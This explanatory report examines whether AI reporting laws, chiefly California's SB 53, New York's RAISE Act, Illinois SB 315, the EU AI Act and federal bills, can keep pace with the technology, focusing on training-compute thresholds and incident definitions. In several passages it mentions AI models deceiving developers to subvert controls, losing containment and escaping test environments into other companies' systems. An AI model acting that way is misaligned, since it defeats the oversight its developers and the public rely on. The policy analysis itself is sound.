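# Can government reporting requirements for AI keep pace with the industry?

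## What AI reporting rules require, and how a rule falls behind

An AI reporting requirement legally obliges a developer to give a government or the public specified information about its models, safety practices or incidents. An early requirement for the most powerful models came from US Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023 and President Donald Trump revoked in January 2025. The European Union included reporting duties in its 2024 AI Act. California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws. The United States has no federal statute of this kind, though bills are before Congress.

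These laws concern a small group of general-purpose systems, the most capable of their time, known in the American texts as frontier models. Legislators fear that such models could help someone build a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack unsupervised, or escape their developer's control. Every one of these rules uses a threshold for the amount of computation used in training to determine which models count. The thresholds date from 2023 and 2024, and legislators have mostly kept them, although developers have since changed how they build models.

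### The parts of a reporting rule

An AI reporting rule must specify who reports, what they report, to whom and how soon. It also needs a trigger, a test for which models, companies or events it covers.

SB 53 is a natural example because the other American laws borrow most of its wording. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's public database of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines two classes of developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers.

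Every frontier developer must post a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or substantially changes an old one. The report gives basic product information: the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and state how far outside evaluators took part. Catastrophic risk is defined narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain listed kinds. Large developers must also publish a frontier AI framework, and review it at least once a year. The framework describes how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, protects its model weights (the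 numbers that make up a trained model) and responds to incidents. Companies may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details.

Developers give other information only to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. All frontier developers must tell the same office about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The incident form covers the date, why the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved internal use. California's public records law does not cover these reports, so outsiders will learn of them mainly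 through an anonymised yearly summary starting in January 2027. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026).

New York's law took its final form on 27 March 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment that brought it closer to California's, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, keeps California's definitions but shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. That period starts when the company determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe one has, whereas California's starts when the incident is discovered. A company that spends two weeks investigating an ambiguous event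 could argue in California that it has not yet discovered an incident, but that argument would be harder to make in New York. New York also requires large developers to file an ownership disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and pay a share of that office's costs.

Illinois enacted the third of these laws when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, as Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* records. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adopts the 72-hour deadline and sends incident reports to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. Its main addition is a yearly independent audit of large developers, starting in 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three statutes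 as one regulatory template, which is fair with respect to the trigger, since all three define a frontier model the same way.

### How training compute is counted

The unit in these definitions is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these operations a developer uses to train a model. FLOPS, by contrast, usually means operations per second and describes a machine's speed. The two are easy to confuse. For example, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by a Washington think tank, defines the unit in the statutory thresholds as operations per second.

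For the language models in question, a rule of thumb gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. The factor of six is roughly the number of operations the computer performs per parameter for each token during training. It uses about two, one multiplication and one addition, to produce the model's prediction, and about four more to work out how the parameter should change to improve the prediction.

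Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The estimate is therefore:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is almost four times the European threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of the American one of 10^26, so the same model is presumed risky in the European Union but falls outside California's definition. A model of its size would cross the European threshold after training on about 4.1 trillion tokens and the American one after about 41 trillion.

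The legal count includes somewhat more than the formula does, because under SB 53 a developer must add the computation for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications to that of the original training run. (Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples; in reinforcement learning the developer rewards a model for good answers.) The statute does not mention the computation used when one model writes training material for another, or when a finished model answers questions. The second omission has become more important with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before replying. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an August 2026 commentary by Michelle Lopes Maldonado, points out that much of these models' cost arises when they answer questions, which a training threshold cannot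 measure.

### The rules side by side

The Great American AI Act has the fullest published comparison to the state laws of any federal proposal. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it as a discussion draft in June 2026. The official text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares its terms with those of the three states, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Obernolte's office gives the sponsors' account of them.

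| Rule and status | Trigger | What developers must report | Deadline for incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US, October 2023; revoked January 2025) | More than 10^26 operations; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | To the federal government: training activities, protection of model weights, results of safety tests | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 (in force; duties for general-purpose models since August 2025) | More than 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption of "systemic risk", which the developer may rebut; the Commission may designate other models | To the European Commission: notice within two weeks that a model meets the test; serious incidents | Without undue delay; the code of practice sets tiers by severity |
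| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | More than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | To the public: transparency reports, safety framework. To the state: incidents, quarterly summaries on internal use | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended March 2026 (from January 2027) | As in California | As in California, plus a statement of ownership | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life |
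| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027; several main duties from 2028) | As in California | As in New York, plus yearly independent audits | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life |
| Great American AI Act (federal discussion draft, June 2026) | More than 10^26 operations and revenue above $50 million; heavier duties above $500 million | To the public: transparency reports, safety framework. To the Commerce Department: incidents, independent audits | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life |

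The American rows have the same threshold because it comes from a common source. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* traces the Illinois threshold to Executive Order 14110, where it also triggered a reporting duty. The threshold is still in use almost two years after the order ended. The Center for Data Innovation finds no strong technical basis for it, and notes that no model on the market had reached it when the White House chose it. The threshold therefore initially singled out the next generation of models, but was a poor indicator of how dangerous any of them would be.

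European law applies its threshold more flexibly. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose a systemic risk, but its developer can rebut this by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a smaller model that it considers a systemic risk. The three American states allow neither adjustment, so whether a model is covered depends only on whether it passes the threshold.

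CSIS compared nine frameworks, including state bills, the European code of practice and voluntary company commitments. Nearly all of them call for covered developers to publish a safety framework, assess risks and take measures to reduce them. They differ on which models, risks and companies to cover, and this scope is also the part of the rules most exposed to technical change.

### Four kinds of lag

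Regulatory lag is the period during which a rule is missing or no longer fits the technology it was written for. The term covers four different problems, and a solution to one may not help with another.

The simplest way for reporting rules to fall behind is for no rule to exist yet. Since the revocation of Executive Order 14110, no general federal law has required American developers to report on their frontier models. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for companies to share models with the government before release. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill drawn from their earlier draft, on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that it was referred to two House committees the same day. Eight weeks later, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this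 Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor. A milder gap can remain after a law is enacted. Illinois has had its law since July 2026, but large developers there need not publish a safety framework under it until January 2028.

A reporting threshold meant for a handful of exceptional systems can also come to cover many more without any change to the law. The first model to pass 10^26 operations was Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, in February 2025, sixteen months after the White House chose that figure. The Center for Data Innovation cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that roughly 30 notable models will exceed the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

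The third problem is that a rule can cover the right companies but require them to report the wrong events. Under the three state laws, theft of a frontier model's weights or loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. Two other categories do not require death or bodily injury. One is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, which may be property damage above $1 billion. The other is deception by a model that subverts its developer's controls, provided the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. An AI system that breaks out of its test environment and enters another company's computers without hurting anyone may therefore fit no category.

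The federal bills define incidents differently. According to Future of Privacy Forum, the Great American AI Act's definition does not require actual harm, though it leaves out deception. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) includes deception, and it counts unauthorised access to model weights and loss of control as incidents even if they cause no injury. In the announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, co-sponsor Erin Houchin cited an AI system that had escaped its developer's testing environment that same week. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that by late August another co-sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add language on containing models because of the intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

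Finally, changing a rule may be slow even when everyone can see the fault. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions in SB 53 every year, beginning by January 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. If the department concluded that 10^26 was the wrong figure, the figure would stay in force until legislators passed a new bill and the governor signed it. A better technical measure would not shorten this delay, because its length depends on institutions.

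These problems can occur together. A rule with an excellent trigger may have a poor list of incidents, and an agency with full power to revise the trigger may lack the power or information to revise the list.

### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

A trigger can be over-inclusive, covering models that do not pose the risk the legislature meant to address, or under-inclusive, leaving out models that do. Suppose the legislature wants reports on every model that could give expert help with a biological weapon. A threshold of 10^26 operations will cover some large models that lack this ability and miss a smaller model that has it, perhaps because its developer used better methods or trained it on the outputs of a larger system (distillation).

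Over-inclusion takes companies' money and staff time, which the Center for Data Innovation calls a compliance tax. It can also bury an agency in reports on ordinary products. Under-inclusion deprives the government of information, and it is harder to notice because companies complain about duties they resent, while a model outside the rule generates neither reports nor complaints. A legislature that judges a threshold by the objections it hears will therefore tend to notice over-inclusion more than under-inclusion.

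California knowingly accepted that SB 53 might miss some dangerous models. In the bill's opening findings, the legislature says it aims to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but acknowledges that their models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that new legislation may then be needed. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act widened coverage by including distilled models, but narrowed it by adding a condition that training had cost at least $100 million in computation. The March 2026 amendment replaced both provisions with California's wording.

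Changing a compute threshold cannot reduce both the number of ordinary models it covers and the number of dangerous ones it misses. Raising the American threshold to 10^27 would exempt the developers of many ordinary models, but also anyone who had built a dangerous model with less compute. Lowering it to 10^25 would cover more dangerous models, but also more ordinary ones. Only a test that tracks risk more closely can reduce both errors at once, and such a test is likely to be harder to write, apply and check. Both errors also grow over time if the threshold stays fixed, because better hardware and larger budgets push more ordinary models above it, while better training methods let more capable models stay below it.

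### Five answers

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's study of the three state laws, argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start with a technology that changes too fast for detailed prescription. Even a transparency law has to prescribe whom it covers and what counts as an incident, and those provisions can go out of date. There are five main views on whether a reporting duty can stay accurate while the technology its trigger is based on keeps changing, and on what kind of trigger, or what power to revise it, gives the duty the best chance.

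- Law will always trail technology, so legislators should write duties in general terms and keep technical quantities out of them.
- Training compute is a good first filter, because a developer can estimate it before training begins and regulators can follow it with closer tests.
- The trigger should be what a model can do, as shown by tests of dangerous capabilities, since capability is what makes a model a risk.
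- The rules should attach to the company, through its revenue or its spending on research, because a company changes more slowly than its models.
- The choice of trigger matters less than the power to change it, and legislatures should give that power to an agency that can act without waiting for a new statute.

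## The view that law will always trail technology and should avoid technical triggers

The case for keeping technical quantities out of AI law starts from the pacing problem, the claim that technology changes faster than law. People who accept it tend to prefer laws that apply to any technology, such as negligence and product liability, along with standards that companies adopt voluntarily. On this view, a threshold of 10^26 operations was bound to become outdated, as will any replacement.

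### The argument, premise by premise

The first premise is that technology changes faster than statutes. The American writer Larry Downes called this a law in his 2009 book *The Laws of Disruption*, writing that "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally". Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who favours light regulation, quotes the line in an essay on the blog Technology Liberation Front and gives three reasons for the gap. Innovators combine existing technologies into new ones, helped by steady growth in computing power. People adopt new tools quickly and soon expect better ones. Governments, he argues, have become more dysfunctional and less able to adapt.

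A fixed threshold becomes more outdated the longer legislators take to revise it. If the quantity it measures grows by a factor of g each year and legislators revise the threshold every T years, the quantity grows by a factor of g^T between revisions. For example, if the computation used in leading training runs doubled every year, it would grow 16-fold (2^4) between revisions four years apart, but only double between yearly revisions.

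The second premise is that a number in a statute reflects how developers built AI when the statute was drafted. When the White House set a threshold of 10^26 operations in 2023, developers made models more capable mainly by training larger ones on more data. They have since relied more on reinforcement learning and reasoning models. Even supporters of thresholds accept that the numbers become outdated. In comments on a draft report for California on frontier models, the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) describes quantitative thresholds as "particularly at risk of becoming obsolete", partly because hardware and algorithms keep improving.

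Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, argued for the third premise, slow revision, in 2011. He said that legal institutions are, if anything, slowing down while technology accelerates. Legislatures are often gridlocked, and agency regulation has "ossified", meaning that procedural demands and the prospect of lawsuits make agencies reluctant to reopen a rule. Courts are slow too. Marchant gave the tongue-in-cheek example of applicants who asked the European Court of Human Rights to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, because they feared it could destroy the Earth. The court declined to delay the experiment, and a spokesperson said a decision on the merits could take several years. Marchant concluded that obsolete rules govern some technologies and that others have no meaningful oversight.

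If all three premises hold, revising a threshold only replaces one outdated number with another. Legislators would do better to write duties that do not depend on how engineers build models. For example, a manufacturer's duty to take reasonable care does not need to be amended when the product changes, because a court decides what was reasonable in the circumstances.

### Repair or restraint

Marchant and Thierer agree on the problem but recommend different responses. Marchant wants new legal tools. Proposals in the literature he draws on include faster rulemaking, specialised courts and sunset clauses, which make a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. All three are based on the idea that lag is an institutional fault that governments can repair.

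Thierer recommends restraint. He sees governments moving from "hard law" (statutes and binding regulations) towards "soft law" (guidance, codes of conduct and voluntary standards), and he expects societies to "muddle through" as they have before. Downes was even more optimistic and mostly welcomed the gap between law and technology. Thierer also complains that academics who worry about the pacing problem call for action without saying what it should be. That complaint applies less to the AI reporting laws, which specify who must report, what and by when.

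Thierer calls his position soft determinism, meaning that technology drives social change but also responds to social pressure. He cites his colleague Tyler Cowen, an economist, who observed that modern transport and communications greatly helped governments to grow in the twentieth century. If technology can also strengthen governments, the claim that law will *always* trail is too strong. A regulator with good technical staff and tools might narrow the gap. The pacing problem alone cannot settle whether the benefits of doing so would outweigh the drawbacks, since Marchant and Thierer both accept that law lags behind technology and still disagree about the remedy.

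### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a related difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that governments can change a technology's course fairly easily early on, when nobody can predict its social consequences. By the time the harms are plain, the technology is often so deeply built into the economy and daily life that controlling it is extremely hard.

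Many scholars see the dilemma as a reason to regulate early. Wendell Wallach, a bioethicist whom Thierer quotes, argues for "upstream" governance, which gives society more control before a technology becomes entrenched. Thierer replies that such proposals amount to the precautionary principle under another name. He describes that principle as the belief that governments should hold back innovations until developers prove them harmless.

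The first half of the dilemma does count against early technical triggers. The White House chose 10^26 operations before any model had reached that figure, so officials had to guess where the danger would begin.

Collingridge's dilemma can be cited against an early threshold, but its second half, that a technology is hard to control once it is established, counts just as much against waiting. Liability and general law respond mainly to harms that have already happened, and by then companies may have built products around the technology and customers may have adapted their working habits to it.

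The dilemma is less of a problem for reporting duties than for bans or licences. A government can impose reporting duties before it understands the harms, because their purpose is to help it understand them, and a mistaken reporting duty is easier to undo than a mistaken ban. But someone still has to decide which events developers must report, which requires guessing what will go wrong. Rules can also become entrenched, just as technologies can. New York and Illinois have adopted California's definition of a frontier model, so correcting it in all three states would now require three legislatures to act.

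### Mistaken assumptions

Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian legal scholar, disputes that speed itself makes rules fail. *Recurring Dilemmas*, her 2007 article on law and technological change, distinguishes four legal problems that a new technology can cause: it may call for a new law, leave people unsure how an existing law applies, make an existing law cover the wrong conduct, or make one obsolete. She argues that rules run into trouble when technology departs from an assumption their drafters built into them. This can happen even when technology changes slowly, and a rule that doesn't rest on such an assumption can survive rapid change, as many technology-neutral rules have.

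American product liability law kept its idea of reasonable care when cars arrived, but it had to change its assumption about who bought from whom. Nineteenth-century courts generally held that a manufacturer owed a duty of care only to its direct buyer, with exceptions for especially dangerous goods such as poisons. That rule suited buyers who dealt directly with makers, but car companies sold through dealers. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), New York's highest court allowed a car owner to recover from the manufacturer after a defective wheel collapsed.

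A compute threshold rests on the assumption that models trained with more computation are more capable, and therefore more dangerous. If every developer doubles its training compute, the threshold covers more models than legislators intended, but it still separates larger training runs from smaller ones. Legislators could handle predictable growth, even if it is exponential, by making the threshold rise automatically each year, as some governments raise tax brackets with inflation.

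If a developer finds a way to get the same capability from a tenth of the computation, a dangerous model may fall below the threshold, and raising the number would only exempt more models like it. Computation no longer indicates capability as the law assumed, so legislators need a different kind of test, however quickly they can revise the old one. The pacing argument does not distinguish this case from the previous one, although only this one gives a strong reason to distrust the number.

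Bennett Moses's point also weakens the case for avoiding technical triggers, because a law without numerical thresholds can still rest on mistaken assumptions. The condition of death or bodily injury in the three state laws is about as technology-neutral as a test can be, yet it can exclude an AI system's escape from its test environment.

### How fast AI's effects arrive

A different challenge to the first premise concerns what law has to keep up with. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) accepts that advanced AI is a transformative technology but argues that the pace at which it transforms society will depend more on human and organisational change than on progress in capabilities. The argument builds on Narayanan and Kapoor's April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, which groups AI with electricity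 and the internet as technologies that are "normal" despite their enormous effects.

*The neglected quadrant in AI strategy* (Neely, 2026) recounts an example that others take from medicine. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years, so patients benefit only as fast as the trials allow. If most of AI's effects are delayed in this way, comparing the dates of model releases and statutes exaggerates the law's lag. Hospitals and employers need time to adopt AI, and legislators have at least some of that time to deal with its effects on hospitals and the labour market.

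This answer works well for many areas of AI policy but is weaker for frontier reporting. The state laws address events that can happen before AI is widely adopted. A thief can copy a model's weights before its developer has sold access to anyone. A model can evade its developer's controls during internal use, and a single capable user may be able to use a model to build a weapon. Slow adoption by hospitals and law firms does not delay these events or slow the changes in training methods that make a compute threshold inaccurate.

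Kapoor and his co-authors regard institutions as a source of stability that also needs serious reform, and they do not treat the bottlenecks as a reason to leave institutions alone. They say that adapting to AI will require evidence about its progress and impacts. Their position is closer to Marchant's than to Thierer's. Reporting requirements are one way for governments to gather that evidence, but the essay's general theses do not establish which trigger would work best.

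### The 2026 objections to compute lines

Doubts about compute thresholds predate the current state laws. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 defence of them, quotes California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asking whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations or on a system's actual risks. Newsom signed SB 53, which includes a threshold of 10^26 operations, the following year.

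The argument moved to Congress in 2026, when David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, criticised a draft federal bill from the AI company Anthropic that used a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces part of his post of 17 October, which opens "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" Sacks wrote that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

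EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, putting the proposed threshold about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 FLOP of leading models. He argued that large companies could absorb the compliance costs more easily than smaller developers. If so, a rule that Anthropic supports for safety reasons could also protect it from competition.

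Sacks is right that 10^25 no longer marks the frontier, since Llama 3.1 405B had already passed it in July 2024. With the word "eventually," he also identifies a real defect of any fixed threshold. But his complaints don't rule out a technical threshold. A higher or indexed number would meet both, and a legislature that wanted to cover only "true frontier companies" would still need a test to identify them.

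Raising the threshold to 10^27 FLOP would spare start-ups, but it would also exempt some frontier models. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes figures from Anthropic indicating that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10^26 FLOP, and often considerably less. A reply to the post says this applies to most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that pushed the frontier of capabilities. Critics also attacked the draft for being too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judges it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

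Joshua Achiam of OpenAI also objected to compute lines in legislation in 2026. But in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, which sets out OpenAI's position, Lehane (2026) calls for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation". A capability trigger is still a technical trigger, because someone must choose the tests and the passing scores, and these can go out of date too. So neither Sacks's complaint about the 10^25 threshold nor OpenAI's proposal supports the claim that legislators should avoid technical triggers altogether.

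### What liability and voluntary standards leave out

The three premises show at most that a fixed number in a statute will become outdated. Concluding that lawmakers should rely on general law instead also requires assuming that general law can serve the same purpose as a reporting duty.

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking government help to slow AI development in step with each other. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports Sacks's reply that they should go ahead and slow down, without an antitrust exemption or a government approval process. He argued that product liability and market pressure already discipline them. Liability has an advantage over a threshold here because it can apply to a small developer's harmful model as well as a large one's, and it leaves each company to choose its own precautions.

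But liability depends on an injured person who can bring a claim. From 9 December 2026, European law will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so a claimant will not need to prove that the maker was careless. The claimant must still show that the software was defective and that the defect caused the harm. An alarming internal test result leaves no injured person to bring a claim, and neither does a theft of model weights that nobody has yet exploited. A government would most like an early warning in these cases. Liability is also a weak deterrent against the largest harms, because a small company cannot pay for damage many times greater than its assets.

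Constantin describes the European rules as the choice Sacks prefers. The European Union, however, imposes liability alongside the AI Act's reporting duties, not in place of them. The two can coexist because a reporting duty does not require a company to get permission before releasing a model. Sacks's argument against an approval process therefore does not apply to laws like California's.

Voluntary standards come closer to a reporting duty, since companies can agree to publish safety frameworks and test results, and can revise them without waiting for a legislature. Several developers published such frameworks before any state required it. But a company can also withdraw or weaken a voluntary commitment when it becomes inconvenient, and a developer with something to hide has the least reason to make one. Soft law can be revised quickly, but it can't compel companies to report, which is the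 purpose of a legal reporting duty.

That leaves a binding duty in general terms. A statute might require the developers of the most capable models to report serious hazards promptly, without setting a numerical threshold. Such wording would adapt well to new training methods, but each company would have to judge whether its model was among the most capable and whether a hazard was serious, at least until a court or agency ruled. Because there are only a handful of leading developers, an informed regulator could perhaps resolve many doubts by talking to them. A start-up further from the frontier would have more trouble knowing whether the duty applied to it, and the companies that Sacks wants to protect might have to pay lawyers for advice.

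LawAI bases its defence of thresholds on this difficulty. Most characteristics that matter to regulators vary continuously, so risk does not jump at a particular number, but governments still draw numerical lines in other fields because they help keep rules narrow and proportionate. The more useful lesson from the pacing problem may be where in the law to put the number. In the three state laws, a wrong number gives the law the wrong scope, whereas the European Act treats its number as a presumption and lets the Commission correct such errors for individual models.

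## The view that training compute is a good first filter

Most supporters of compute thresholds accept that a count of operations is a poor measure of danger, and want to use it only to pick out the few models that deserve a closer look. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute in Oxford, makes the fullest case for this. LawAI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* takes much the same position. Both appeared after the White House had chosen its threshold of 10^26 operations, but they set out the reasoning on which the current laws rest. Before California passed SB 53, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom had requested, likewise called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools".

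### What compute has in its favour

Compute is useful as a filter only if it tracks danger at least roughly. Researchers have found that loss, a measure of a model's prediction errors, falls predictably as training compute increases. These relationships are known as scaling laws. Models with lower loss tend to do better at practical tasks, and more capable models can do more harm if someone misuses them or if they pursue aims their developers did not intend. Heim and Koessler stress that each of these links is imperfect, which makes compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

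Abilities can also appear suddenly as models grow. LawAI's article gives the example of early versions of GPT-3, which scored close to zero on arithmetic until training reached about 2 × 10^22 operations and then improved sharply. Some researchers think such jumps come from tests that give no credit for nearly correct answers. But for many dangerous tasks only complete success matters, so LawAI still expects surprises, and the largest training runs are a sensible place to look for them.

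Small specialised models are the clearest exception. LawAI's article cites MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool that normally avoids toxic molecules. When researchers reversed that goal, it produced tens of thousands of potential poisons in less than six hours. A threshold designed for general-purpose models would miss a tool like this. Heim and Koessler leave part of the problem to other rules and are unsure whether a separate compute threshold for biology makes sense.

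Hooker (2024) asks in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* whether bigger models are always better and whether risk changes at any particular amount of compute. Heim and Koessler concede that compute is a crude measure, but reply that Hooker misjudges the threshold's purpose. A filter can work even if risk does not jump at 10^26 operations, provided that most of the models worth examining are above that threshold.

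Compute also has a practical advantage over tests of the finished model, because a developer can estimate it before training starts. The formula given earlier uses only the planned number of parameters and training tokens, and a company about to spend millions of dollars on a run will have settled both. A government can therefore ask for notice, and for protection of the model's weights, while training is under way.

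Outsiders can check the figure too, if they have the right records. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service that Heim co-wrote, give a second formula based on hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × training time × share of peak speed achieved

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of roughly 10^15 operations per second. At 40% of peak speed, such a cluster would need about 177 days to perform 10^26 operations. Cloud companies already record chip-hours for billing, so an inspector could check a developer's declaration against those records without seeing the model's design or training data. Across 23 models, Erben and colleagues found that the two formulas gave results differing by a factor of 1.4 on average, which is small compared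 with the tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds.

Estimates made without access to a company's records can be badly wrong. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December 2026 that people outside the company had generally overestimated the compute behind its Claude models, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Leading laboratories usually keep these figures secret from competitors, so a regulator would need a legal right to see them. Erben and colleagues consider it unclear whether the AI Act lets officials obtain data from cloud companies.

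### Deciding whom to examine and what to require

Heim and Koessler would use a compute threshold to decide which developers a regulator should look at, then use model tests and risk assessments to decide which safeguards those developers must adopt. Debates about thresholds often conflate these two decisions. They argue that the cruder a measure is, the less costly and easier to reverse the duties based on it should be. Compute alone can trigger a duty to notify the government or test a model, but a costly, permanent safeguard should depend on the test results. Some precautions, such as protecting the model's weights, may have to start before the results are in, but the developer should be able to relax them if they prove unnecessary.

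Regulators in other fields also use simple thresholds to decide what needs closer scrutiny. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an assessment of ecological risk by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and studies the risk further only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks they create. Heim and Koessler would not use training compute as a filter in most other AI law, because a small model can infringe copyright or discriminate against job applicants as easily as a large one.

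Executive Order 14110 fit this scheme well because crossing its threshold mainly triggered reporting duties. The state laws fit it less well. In California, the heavier duties depend on the developer's revenue, not on test results, and a developer cannot exempt a model from the law by showing that it is harmless.

Transformer adds that if the tests show a new generation of models has no dangerous abilities, legislators can raise the threshold above that generation and concentrate on the next one.

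### False alarms and misses

The later tests should show when the threshold has caught a harmless model, but they can't correct for a dangerous model it misses, because nobody is obliged to test that model.

The costs are unequal as well when the duty is only to report. Suppose, with invented figures, that one report takes $500,000 of the developer's and the agency's time. Suppose also that a report on a truly dangerous model would let the government reduce the chance of a $1 billion disaster by five percentage points. The report would then be worth 0.05 × $1 billion, or $50 million, and missing that model would cost as much as 100 needless reports. If p is the probability that a given model is dangerous, requiring a report is worthwhile when:

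p × $50 million > $0.5 million

This holds whenever p is above 1%. A legislature could accept 98 false alarms for every two dangerous models, and the benefit would still exceed the cost. But if the law also delayed the model's release, at a cost of $25 million, the same benefit would justify the duty only when p was above 50%. A delay might prevent more harm than a report, which would lower that threshold, but the case for covering many models is much stronger for reports than for restrictions.

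The calculation assumes that the hundredth needless report does no more harm than the first. But an agency with a small staff may not read an important report in time because it is working through the others, so there is a limit to how many false alarms it can tolerate.

Light duties can apply at a low compute threshold, but strict duties should apply only at a high one, as Heim and Koessler recommend. In the actual laws, the lower threshold carries the stricter duties. The European threshold is a tenth of the American one, yet developers above it must assess and mitigate systemic risks and secure their models as well as report.

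### The European presumption

The AI Act partly makes up for its low compute threshold by letting developers contest the classification. A model legally counts as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. A model that passes the threshold is only presumed to have these capabilities.

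Under Article 52(2), a developer that notifies the Commission of such a model can try to show that the model does not pose systemic risk despite its size, for example with evaluations that place it well behind the leading models. If the Commission accepts this, the duties attached to systemic risk no longer apply. The developer bears the burden of proof, since it has the best access to the evidence.

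The standard of comparison probably moves with the technology. Heim and Koessler read the definition as referring to the most advanced models at any given time, since the Act fixes no date. Llama 3.1 405B was close to the frontier in July 2024. A company that trained an equally capable model with the same compute in late 2026 would still cross the threshold, but it could point to many stronger systems to argue against the presumption. Such arguments can correct some of the over-inclusion that builds up as models improve, even if nobody amends the threshold.

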